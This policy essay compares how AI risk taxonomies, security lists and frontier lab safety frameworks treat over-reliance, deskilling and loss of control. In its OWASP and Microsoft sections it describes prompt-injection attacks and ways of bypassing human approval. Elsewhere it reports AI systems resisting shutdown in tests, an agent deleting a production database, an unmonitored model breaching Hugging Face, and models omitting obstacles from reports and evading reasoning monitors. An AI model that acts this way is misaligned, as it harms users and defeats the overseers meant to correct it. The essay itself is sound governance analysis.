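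The report and NIST also use different standards of evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act early but leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The report therefore includes risks for which the only evidence comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis, while NIST's rule excludes most such risks. So Bengio's group and NIST could agree on how likely loss of control is and still disagree on whether to list it.

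### Active and passive loss of control

The report's section on loss of control covers only active loss of control, such as AI systems disabling the monitoring of their own behaviour. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues exclude passive loss of control, which comes from over-reliance on AI across society. They refer readers to the section on human autonomy, which they say "partly" discusses similar scenarios.

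"Partly" is accurate because the autonomy section is mostly about individuals' critical thinking, automation bias, mental health and emotional dependence on chatbots. Passive loss of control can happen without problems in any of these areas. For example, a country's banks might, one after another, let AI systems decide who gets a loan, until after some years no bank employs anyone who could do the job. This could happen even if each bank's managers judged their system's accuracy correctly and no employee fell for a wrong recommendation. The banks could then no longer lend without the systems, even if a regulator wanted them to. Neither section fully covers this loss of control by institutions.

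The two kinds are still worth separating because active loss of control requires unusual capabilities and passive loss of control does not. The report lists several of these capabilities, including deception, evasion of oversight, and the ability of a system to make and maintain copies of itself. A developer could test a model for every capability on the list and find none, without learning whether the model's users were giving up decisions they ought to keep.

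The separation is weakest at deployment. Whether a capable and misaligned system could cause a loss of control depends on how critical its surroundings are, what it can access and what it has permission to do. People decide all of these, often under pressure from competitors. If an electricity company gradually lets an AI system run its grid because the system works well, the company is losing control passively and also supplying the access and permissions that an active loss of control would require. The report would put the handover under human autonomy and any later escape under malfunctions.

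### What agents could do in 2025 and can do now

Bengio and colleagues conclude that current systems lack the capabilities to cause an active loss of control. One of their reasons, that agents could not work unaided for long, has quickly become dated.

The report came out in February 2026 and uses evidence published before December 2025. At that point agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The length of the tasks they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On longer tasks they lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. They could not yet plan and book a trip.

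In the same month, NIST described agents as able to "work autonomously for hours", but this measures how long an agent runs, and an agent can run for hours on a job that a person would finish in one. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which a panel co-chaired by Bengio published in July, offers a better comparison. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that agents could complete doubled every four to seven months. If that rate continues, the panel expects agents to soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. By December 2026, the best agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the claim that agents reliably fail on longer tasks is out of date, at least for software.

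Being able to complete longer tasks removes only one obstacle to active loss of control. A system would also have to evade oversight, keep running after people tried to shut it down, and combine these abilities in the real world. The panel reports that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Outside the laboratory, it finds no scientific guarantees that agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence of cases in which they have not. It also says that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

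These findings make loss of control harder to exclude under a rule like NIST's, because researchers have now run experiments on at least some of its components. They don't change which category it belongs in.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 is a law, so its categories determine legal obligations. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers, the companies that develop these systems and put them on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

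Automation bias appears in a list of what the provider must enable the human overseers to do. They must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely or over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
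- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The Act therefore treats over-reliance as one way human oversight can fail, not as a separate risk category. Such a failure matters because oversight is supposed to protect other people, such as an applicant whom a recruiter rejects on a program's advice. NIST and the International AI Safety Report also consider the effects of reliance on the user.

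Article 14 connects human reliance with system autonomy more directly than either of those documents. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's autonomy, risks and context of use. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer (the organization that uses the system), or both. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This guards against one person's uncritical approval, though two people who both trust the system can make the same mistake.

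Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, but awareness does not guarantee better decisions. The article doesn't mention the loss of skills, although an overseer who can no longer do the task unaided will struggle to interpret the output. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. That should cover the skills overseers have at the start, but it doesn't specifically address skills that fade after years of supervising.

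Emotional dependence mostly falls outside Article 14 as well, because a companion chatbot is not usually a high-risk system. Another article bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. A chatbot designed to exploit lonely users might break that rule, but people can also become dependent on a chatbot that doesn't manipulate them. An agent that maintains an ordinary website, like Grigorev's, would probably not count as high-risk either.

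Loss of control, in the sense of escape, falls under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". The recitals, which explain the Act's purposes, mention unintended problems of control and models that copy themselves, and the Code of Practice accompanying these rules names loss of control. The International AI Safety Report points out that the Act uses "systemic" for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose AI, while the report uses it for the results of widespread deployment. The report therefore classifies loss of control as a malfunction and automation bias as a systemic risk, while EU law treats loss of control as a systemic risk and automation bias as a matter of oversight. Combining the two lists by matching their headings would misplace both risks.

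The Act's legal purpose explains most of this. A legislature can order a provider to build a usable interface and a deployer to appoint trained staff, but it can't order a recruiter to stop being biased. For loss of control, it is most useful to regulate the developer of the underlying model, since other companies may build that model into thousands of products.

### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

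China's framework puts dependence and loss of control in the same category. TC260, a standards committee under the country's internet regulator, published version 2.0 with the national computer emergency response centre in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the framework covers nearly thirty risks and is not binding, but could preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

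TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, from 2024, sorts AI risks by source into inherent risks, which stem from technical flaws, and application risks, which stem from misuse, abuse and malicious use. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary for European readers, describes a third category added in version 2.0. These "derivative" risks are the broader effects of large-scale adoption on society and the environment, such as job losses, pressure on energy supplies, and threats to education and innovation.

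Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes several of the derivative risks. One is that products built on human-like interaction can make users emotionally dependent, which then shapes their behaviour. Another is that AI may make a sudden leap in intelligence, acquire outside resources by itself, replicate, develop self-awareness and seek power, "creating risks of vying with humanity for control". Sheehan and Singer add that reliance on AI tools could erode people's capacity for independent learning, research and creative work, which is close to deskilling.

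The derivative category seems to sort risks by whether they affect society as a whole. Under that rule, it makes sense to group a generation that cannot learn without AI with AI systems that compete with people for control. Sorting strictly by source would probably have separated them. A system's tendency to replicate and seek power is a property of the system, so it would be expected among the inherent risks, while a student's reliance on a chatbot comes from how the student uses it, which suggests an application risk.

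Version 2.0 also uses the phrase "loss of control" in two senses. One is AI escaping human control. The other is loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which terrorists might get from an AI system, so most other taxonomies would call it malicious use. A search for the phrase would return both risks.

The document also gives much more prominence to loss of control to AI than to emotional dependence. Version 2.0 added a governance principle that includes preventing such loss of control, and an appendix on trustworthy AI starts by requiring that humans keep final decision-making authority at critical stages. For extreme situations, the committee proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control". According to extracts published by Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, developers should also test regularly whether a model could pose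 a risk of technical loss of control. These measures resemble the stop button in Article 14, but the Chinese committee connects them to the survival of humanity, while the EU article is about the use of particular products.

TC260 sorts risks by source partly because it writes technical standards, and its framework centers on matching risks with technical countermeasures. If a risk comes from a flaw in a model, the countermeasure can go into a standard for developers. This is harder for derivative risks, since no single developer causes mass unemployment or a decline in learning. There is also a political reason. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory whom Jiang quotes, says the framework is meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Sheehan and Singer say that an AI system beyond human control would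 also be beyond the Communist Party's control.

Version 2.0 also grades risks from low to extremely serious, based on the system's level of intelligence, what people use it for and how widely they use it. An office that adopts a writing assistant and a ministry that hands its decisions to an advanced model could both face a risk of dependence, but the ministry's should get a much higher grade. Ten days after releasing the framework, TC260 invited organizations to help turn the grading system into a formal standard. Sheehan and Singer think Chinese regulators are likely to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than American regulators. TC260's categories may therefore soon have more practical effect than NIST's.

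TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that it updates the risk classification but keeps the same basic approach of classifying risks, countering them technically and governing them comprehensively. The framework's table of contents still has three risk categories, although the English version calls the third "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another. The main addition for agents is an appendix with a separate framework for managing their risks. The committee writes in the preface that AI is moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that agents have become better at planning, calling tools and working across applications. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that its speed and direction might exceed what people can predict and control.

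## Security lists that treat human trust as a weak point

Security engineers sort risks by weakness. Each entry in a security list names a weakness that an attacker can exploit or a fault can trigger, and recommends controls, measures that remove the weakness or limit the damage. For example, an unlocked door is a weakness, and a lock is the control. This sorting favours risks that a builder can address.

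The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is an online community, led by a nonprofit foundation, that publishes free security guidance. Its Top 10 lists are a common baseline in security programmes, according to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. OWASP now has one list for applications built on large language models and another for agents.

### Excessive Agency and Overreliance in the language model list

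OWASP's 2023 list for language model applications had separate entries for Excessive Agency (eighth) and Overreliance (ninth). The Overreliance entry, *LLM09*, covers people or systems that trust a model's false output without checking it. Two of its four "attack scenarios" have no attacker. In one, a model plagiarizes by accident, and in the other, a software team relies too heavily on a model's suggestions and accepts insecure code.

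In the 2025 edition, OWASP replaced the over-reliance entry with *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, which defines the weakness as false or misleading output that appears credible. It calls over-reliance "a related issue" that makes the effects of misinformation worse. Much of the advice is the same as before, such as cross-checking output and warning users about the model's limits, but OWASP added that human reviewers need training to avoid over-reliance. Because the new entry places the weakness in the output rather than the user, it could, like IBM's Atlas, lead a developer to think that a more accurate model is a complete fix.

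Excessive Agency kept its name and rose to sixth place. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the weakness that lets a system take damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whatever made the model malfunction. It has three possible root causes:

- **Excessive functionality.** The agent's tools can do more than the job requires. An agent that only needs to read documents may have a tool that can also change and delete them.
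- **Excessive permissions.** A tool has more access to other systems than it needs, such as an account that opens every user's files when the agent is working for one user.
- **Excessive autonomy.** The system takes high-impact actions without an independent check, for example by deleting a user's documents without asking.

OWASP illustrates all three with an assistant that summarizes a user's email but can also send messages. A malicious email tricks it into forwarding sensitive information to the attacker. The developer could prevent this with a tool that only reads mail, with a login that only permits reading, or by making the user press "send" on every message. Only the last safeguard depends on the user paying attention.

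Nobody attacked Grigorev, but his accident fits this entry well, because his agent had both excessive permissions and excessive autonomy.

In 2023, OWASP's *LLM08* recommended that a human approve all of a system's actions before it takes them, but the 2025 entry recommends approval only for "high-impact actions". This change should reduce the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. However, someone now has to decide in advance which actions are high-impact, and if they miss one, no one reviews it.

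OWASP (2026) published a third edition in August. For the first time, the project checked its members' votes against a record of incidents, as the security company Invicti explains in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The record held 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

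| Edition | Excessive Agency | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8th | 9th, as a separate entry |
| 2025 | 6th | Within Misinformation, 9th |
| 2026 | 3rd | No separate entry; Misinformation is 7th |

Practitioner votes and incident data both supported moving Excessive Agency up the list. They differed most on Misinformation, which ranked near the bottom by votes and near the top by incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the 2026 definition of Misinformation covers output credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action, so a person believing the model is now only one of three routes to harm.

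### Four entries in the list for agents

OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, and more than 100 experts worked on it. The list treats the model as an actor with tools and memory, whereas OWASP's language model list treats it as a component of an application. Its guiding principle is "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) explains as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Six of the ten entries cover risks such as hijacked goals, stolen credentials and poisoned memory. The other four have more to do with human reliance or agents acting on their own.

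In tool misuse (ASI02), an agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of a tool that accepts loosely worded commands, such as a request to clean up old items. An attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old, so it deletes them and then sends the affected data outside the company. Every step is within the agent's permissions, so an ordinary access check would not stop the attack. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the project, recommends a set of controls for agents in general, of which the most relevant here are strict limits on what each tool can do, a sandbox that isolates the agent from other systems, and approval of individual actions. Microsoft includes ambiguous instructions among the causes of tool misuse, so the entry also covers accidents.

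In a cascading failure (ASI08), one fault spreads from agent to agent. For example, a security agent might misread harmless network traffic as a coordinated attack. Other agents accept the alert as authoritative and start shutting systems down, causing an outage although nobody attacked the company. Aikido, a security company, lists isolation between agents, rate limits, automatic cut-offs and advance testing of multi-step plans as controls. The agents in this example make the same mistake as an over-reliant person by acting on a warning without checking it. OWASP's list therefore covers misplaced trust without an attacker, but only when the trusting party is a machine.

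Human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) is the entry about people's trust in agents. In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker plants false information in an assistant's memory. The assistant then tells a finance worker that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements, and the worker approves the fraudulent payment. The attacker may also use emotional manipulation or a false explanation of the agent's reasoning. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of attack "agent-mediated deception" because the attacker reaches the victim through an agent the victim already trusts.

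The controls for ASI09 are meant to give users evidence beyond the agent's own claims. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* recommends explicit confirmation by a person, audit logs that nobody can alter, and visual cues that distinguish high-impact actions from routine ones. SecureFlag adds that each recommendation should include verifiable information about the source of its data, and that the system should block actions without it. In the payment example, the worker would then see that the "verification" came from a note in the assistant's memory rather than the supplier's records. Both companies sell security products or training, but these measures do not require any particular product.

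Rogue agents (ASI10) depart from their intended purpose because of an attack, a faulty component or gradual drift in their behaviour. Suppose an agent that maintains a company's servers starts giving itself new jobs and leaves them out of its reports. Each job might look legitimate, so a supervisor who checks them one at a time could miss the change. Sotiropoulos recommends monitoring agents for drift and unexpected tool use, and treating anomalies as seriously as a threat from an employee. SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents*, produced in partnership with OWASP, also mentions "kill switches" that quickly revoke an agent's tools or connections. OWASP's example is the agent that deleted a production database at Replit, a coding platform.

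### Where over-trust without an attacker fits

Tool misuse, cascading failures and rogue agents can all begin with an ordinary fault, but human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09), as its name suggests, normally requires an exploiter. Aikido includes misaligned agents as well as attackers in that role. The category can also be read more loosely, because Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario's announcement of the list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describes it as confident explanations that misled operators into approving harmful actions, without mentioning an attacker. Under that reading, a clerk's approval of a bad payment because of an unintentional error by the agent would also count.

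Even the looser reading does not clearly cover slow deskilling. Suppose an agent checks a company's invoices correctly for three years, until nobody in the finance department can check one without it. Nobody has deceived the staff or approved a harmful action, and the agent has worked as intended. If an attacker later corrupts the agent, the fraudulent payment would fall under ASI09, but the earlier loss of skill that left the department unable to notice it would not fall under any category.

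Sotiropoulos also matches the entries to eight kinds of deployment, from assistants built into office software to networks of agents that belong to different organizations. Human-agent trust exploitation is a priority for the first six kinds but not for the last two, which are systems of many agents working together. This makes sense for security if such systems require fewer human approvals, because an attacker then has fewer to exploit. For passive loss of control, the priorities might be reversed, because people may already have stopped supervising a system that no longer requires their approval.

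### Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find flaws, published its *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*. The team had been cataloguing AI failures since 2019 (Microsoft, *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents*, 2025). The taxonomy uses failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for working out how each part of a system could fail and what would happen next. This method can be applied to failures that involve no attacker, and the taxonomy covers safety as well as security.

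Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy lists organizational knowledge loss as a safety failure, in which an organization delegates so much to agents that it loses knowledge of its own work. A finance department that can no longer check an invoice would be an example. The taxonomy covers a gradual human loss that OWASP's agent list omits, although it describes the loss for the organization, not the individual worker.

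The second version, which Microsoft describes in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), draws on a year of tests against deployed agents and adds seven failure modes, including attacks through compromised plugins and images that carry hidden instructions for an agent. None of the seven concerns human knowledge, and Microsoft's account of the test results doesn't mention it. This is probably because a red team can show within days that a reviewer will approve a dangerous request, but a department forgets how to do its work too gradually for such tests to detect.

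Failures of human approval are much more prominent. The 2025 version already included "human-in-the-loop bypass", meaning ways around a required human approval, and it was the most consistently exploited failure in the tests that followed. Microsoft reports that testers wore reviewers down with repeated requests, influenced the model's decision about whether to ask for approval, and split harmful actions into steps that each seemed too minor to need review. In several tests, after someone had started the agent, an outside input led to serious results, such as stolen data, with no further human involvement.

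Only the first method clearly depends on a person becoming careless. With the second, the person never sees a request, so training them to be more sceptical would not help. With the third, a reviewer could judge every step sensibly and still miss the combined effect. An auditor who counted all three failures as over-reliance would blame reviewers for decisions they never had the chance to make.

Microsoft's remedies mostly change the approval process. The company recommends that developers use fixed rules to decide when the system asks for approval, break combined actions into their parts, and require stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse. It also recommends generating the summary the reviewer sees from the agent's actual tool calls, because a compromised agent may describe its plan misleadingly. This could help catch mistakes by uncompromised agents too. A summary taken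 from the commands might have shown Grigorev that his agent was about to delete the live system.

### The case for a narrow category, and the objection

Security engineers have a good reason to concentrate on exploitation: they can enforce the controls. OWASP (2026) quotes Steve Wilson, founder of the language model list, who wants developers to assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and to limit what it can access, decide and do. A developer can remove an agent's permission to delete records and confirm that deletion no longer works, but no similar test can confirm that a clerk will be sceptical on a given day. The limit on deletion also protects a clerk who has lost the skill to spot a mistake, so the list's controls reduce some of the harm from deskilling, although the list doesn't name it.

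Attackers also make misplaced trust more expensive. Suppose a payment agent wrongly clears one invoice in 10,000 at random. A clerk who approves everything will lose the company little on average, because most invoices are small. But an attacker who learns how to cause the error can trigger it on the largest invoice of the year, and then do it again. The average error rate greatly understates this second risk, even though the clerk behaves the same way in both cases.

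The objection to treating human trust as a security weakness is that much over-reliance involves no attack. OWASP itself provides some of the best examples. Its 2025 Misinformation entry cites Air Canada, which lost a lawsuit after its chatbot gave travellers false information, and court cases in which lawyers relied on precedents that ChatGPT had invented. It also describes a company whose inaccurate medical chatbot harms patients, and notes that this requires no active attacker. The 2026 incident record strengthens the objection, because misinformation ranked far higher by incidents than practitioners had ranked it. Those incidents came from vulnerability databases, which are designed to record software flaws and would be unlikely to include a worker's gradual loss of skill.

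Ten entries can't cover everything, and emotional dependence on a chatbot can reasonably be left to a taxonomy of workplace or social risks. The case for leaving out deskilling is weaker, because human approval is one of OWASP's controls for Excessive Agency and appears again in the advice on tool misuse and exploited trust. If approvers can no longer judge what they approve, those controls weaken, and an attacker benefits even without having caused the change.

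Security guidance from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre treats over-reliance as a separate vulnerability. A security team that does the same could test the people who approve requests as it tests other controls. Each month, it could mix a few harmless but clearly wrong requests in with the real ones and count how many the approvers reject.

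## Safety frameworks that select risks by severity

OWASP's lists cover weaknesses in software that companies already use. The safety frameworks published by the largest AI developers are much more selective. They include a risk only if it could cause severe harm and tests can show how close a model has come to causing it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use their frameworks to decide how to train and release models, so a risk that isn't included is unlikely to delay a launch.

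### The entry test

The most explicit test is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It counts harm as severe if thousands of people would die or be gravely injured, or if the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
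- Measurable: OpenAI has or can build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the level defined above.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with tools from about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can repair it.

Deskilling would probably fail OpenAI's criterion that a risk be measurable. Hospitals might rely on AI diagnosis until few doctors can diagnose a patient unaided, and thousands of people might then die during a long outage. This harm is plausible, severe and arguably net new, but OpenAI's evaluations measure what a model can do, so they would give the same result however much skill the doctors had lost. It is unclear whether deskilling would meet the last criterion, that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Hospitals can retrain doctors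 while enough skilled ones remain to teach them, but after a generation there might be none.

The Preparedness Framework has no categories for automation bias, over-reliance or deskilling. OpenAI addresses some related questions elsewhere, for example in research on how its models affect users' emotional well-being.

The other two companies describe the scope of their frameworks more generally. Google DeepMind (2025) presents its framework as a way to identify and mitigate severe risks from advanced models. It relies on "critical capability levels", abilities that could make a model severely dangerous unless the company takes precautions. None of these levels concerns over-reliance or deskilling. Google DeepMind uses the framework alongside Google's broader AI Principles. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks,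 which would not include everyday over-reliance.

### Autonomous action, AI research and misalignment

In April 2025, OpenAI split its Model Autonomy category into three. AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, became a tracked category alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities. The other two became "research categories", which OpenAI studies because they could contribute to severe harm, though they do not yet meet the five criteria. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Autonomous replication and adaptation includes a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources.

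One of OpenAI's reasons for the split was that self-improvement requires different evaluations from the other two, which is close to the Eticas rule of one test per risk. OpenAI made other changes at the same time, and these divided safety experts. According to Fortune (2025), some praised the clearer categories and the attention to autonomous replication, while others voiced concerns.

OpenAI treats long-range autonomy mainly as something that makes other abilities more dangerous. If a model is rated High in any tracked category, OpenAI may require a report on safeguards against misalignment. Its framework would not cover a mistake like the one Grigorev's agent made, because losing one website's data is far below the severity threshold.

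*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's main table supports this, since a High rating for self-improvement requires only security controls. The potential response for long-range autonomy would partly address this objection, but it is less firm than a requirement in the main table.

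Google DeepMind, by contrast, has moved machine-learning research and misalignment into one section in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026. The section has critical levels for the ability to do AI research and a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness. Combining them makes sense if the worry is a model that can both help build its successors and hide what it is doing, but OpenAI's split makes it easier to see which of these abilities a model has.

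### What happens at a threshold

OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. For a Critical model, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards.

For self-improvement, a model is rated High if, compared with 2024, it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It is rated Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace continuing for several months.

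Astra was the first model to reach a Critical threshold, which was for cybersecurity. The rating led to delays and stronger safeguards but did not prevent release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, but work on Astra could continue where it met new security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, confirmed the Critical rating. By November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that this was also OpenAI's first external release with a High rating for self-improvement.

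Thresholds also depend on a company estimating its models' abilities correctly. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

When a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. According to ConductAtlas, a corporate governance body must approve the safety case before general release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, describes the update as an improvement but one that still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

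Anthropic now puts less emphasis on fixed thresholds. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model if it was far enough below the capability thresholds, or if it had passed one and the stricter ASL-3 safeguards were in place. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July, consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and Risk Reports with provisions for external review, with the safety levels in an appendix. A Risk Report could in principle discuss how heavily people depend on a model, which is hard to express as a capability threshold.

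OpenAI is also changing its approach. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and says it is working on a framework for this. But its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) still uses the three tracked categories from 2025.

### The EU Code of Practice

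The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission describes it as voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose "systemic risk". According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these companies must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
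- loss of control;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

They must then reduce the risks and repeat the assessment until every risk is acceptable.

The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with EU and Californian law, uses almost the same words. Read literally, the definition could include passive loss of control. If a country's electricity grid cannot run without a model, its operators may be unable to shut the model down safely even though it obeys every command. But the causes OpenAI lists, such as misalignment, deception and self-improvement, all arise in the AI system.

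The Code leaves more room for human-side risks outside its four specified risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that companies must also look for other systemic risks, including those to public health, fundamental rights and societal well-being. A developer could identify mass dependence on its model as one of these. However, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) limits its safety chapter to providers of models, not of AI systems, so a developer would find it easier to leave dependence to the companies that build products from its model.

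The legal framework also sets a lower bar for severity. OpenAI's governance document includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. An accident that killed 200 people would meet this threshold but not the Preparedness Framework's. The threshold is still a poor fit for harm that builds up over years, because it covers only single incidents.

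### Manipulation as the boundary case

Manipulation is a capability of the system, but it causes harm only by changing what people believe or do. The companies have disagreed about whether it belongs in these frameworks, and OpenAI has treated it in two ways.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It argued that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it would instead address persuasion through rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

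Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes contexts. The company classifies this level as misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. That category fits a government that uses a model to spread propaganda better than it fits a chatbot that manipulates a lonely user to keep the conversation going, because in the chatbot's case nobody may have intended the harm.

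By May 2026, OpenAI was again listing harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, this time in its governance document. The Preparedness Framework had not changed, so OpenAI probably listed it because of the law rather than because it had reassessed the risk's severity. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. It says monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing models beforehand, partly because many of them involve influence campaigns.

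Google DeepMind (2026) also calls its manipulation level exploratory, but it has developed a way to test for the risk. Researchers measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to a comparison group without AI, an AI group with explicit steering or an AI group with non-explicit steering. Afterwards they measure attitudes again, observe behaviour and debrief the participants. The method measures how effectively a model manipulates people and how prone it is to do so.

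This experiment weakens one reason for excluding over-reliance. If a company can test how a model changes people's beliefs, it can also test how often people accept the model's wrong answers. Automation bias could then meet the measurability requirement, although it might still fail on severity. Deskilling would remain difficult to measure because a test before release is too short for people to lose a skill.

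Anthropic's 2025 capability thresholds covered weapons and AI research but not persuasion. A developer that follows the EU Code, however, must now address the risk of manipulation even if its own framework does not cover it.

### Human reviewers as part of the safeguards

OpenAI's framework addresses over-reliance indirectly, through the people who check its models. Possible safeguards include requiring human approval of an agent's actions and using a monitoring system that alerts people to dangerous behaviour. To show that alerts work, OpenAI suggests either blocking the flagged actions or citing studies in which users with the right expertise reliably understood the alerts and acted on them in time. An overseer with automation bias would fail such a study. As in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, over-reliance matters here because it can defeat oversight.

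The monitoring OpenAI has used since the Hugging Face incident reduces this problem in one respect. Automated classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass concerns to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff who are unsure are therefore expected to stop the model, whereas a person shown an approval prompt can easily say yes without much thought. The system does not protect against staff who dismiss alarms too readily.

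Reviewers' skill can also affect whether a model counts as dangerous. OpenAI's governance document lists a model's ability to insert subtle flaws that survive expert review as one sign of the second tier of loss-of-control risk. If experts lose practice because AI does most of their work, a model could reach that tier without becoming more capable. To keep the threshold stable, a company therefore has to measure its reviewers' skill as well as its models' capabilities.

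The system card for GPT-6.2 gives a practical reason to do so. Mowshowitz reports that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. Someone who trusts a report that omits an obstacle might approve a project without learning about it. The omission is a fault in the system, but how much harm it causes depends on whether the person checks the report.

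### Severity and gradual harm

The best argument for selecting risks by severity is that safety work is expensive and attention is limited. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. If the company had to take similar precautions against every known risk, it would have less time and money for those that could kill thousands of people. A short list of risks also makes it easier for outsiders to check whether a company has followed its own rules.

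Severity matters more when harm is irreversible, as when someone releases a pathogen. Testing models before release is therefore especially valuable for biological weapons risks, and a capability threshold gives developers a fixed point at which to act. Waiting to see how people use a product is more reasonable when there is time to respond, as when a company can correct a misleading chatbot after complaints.

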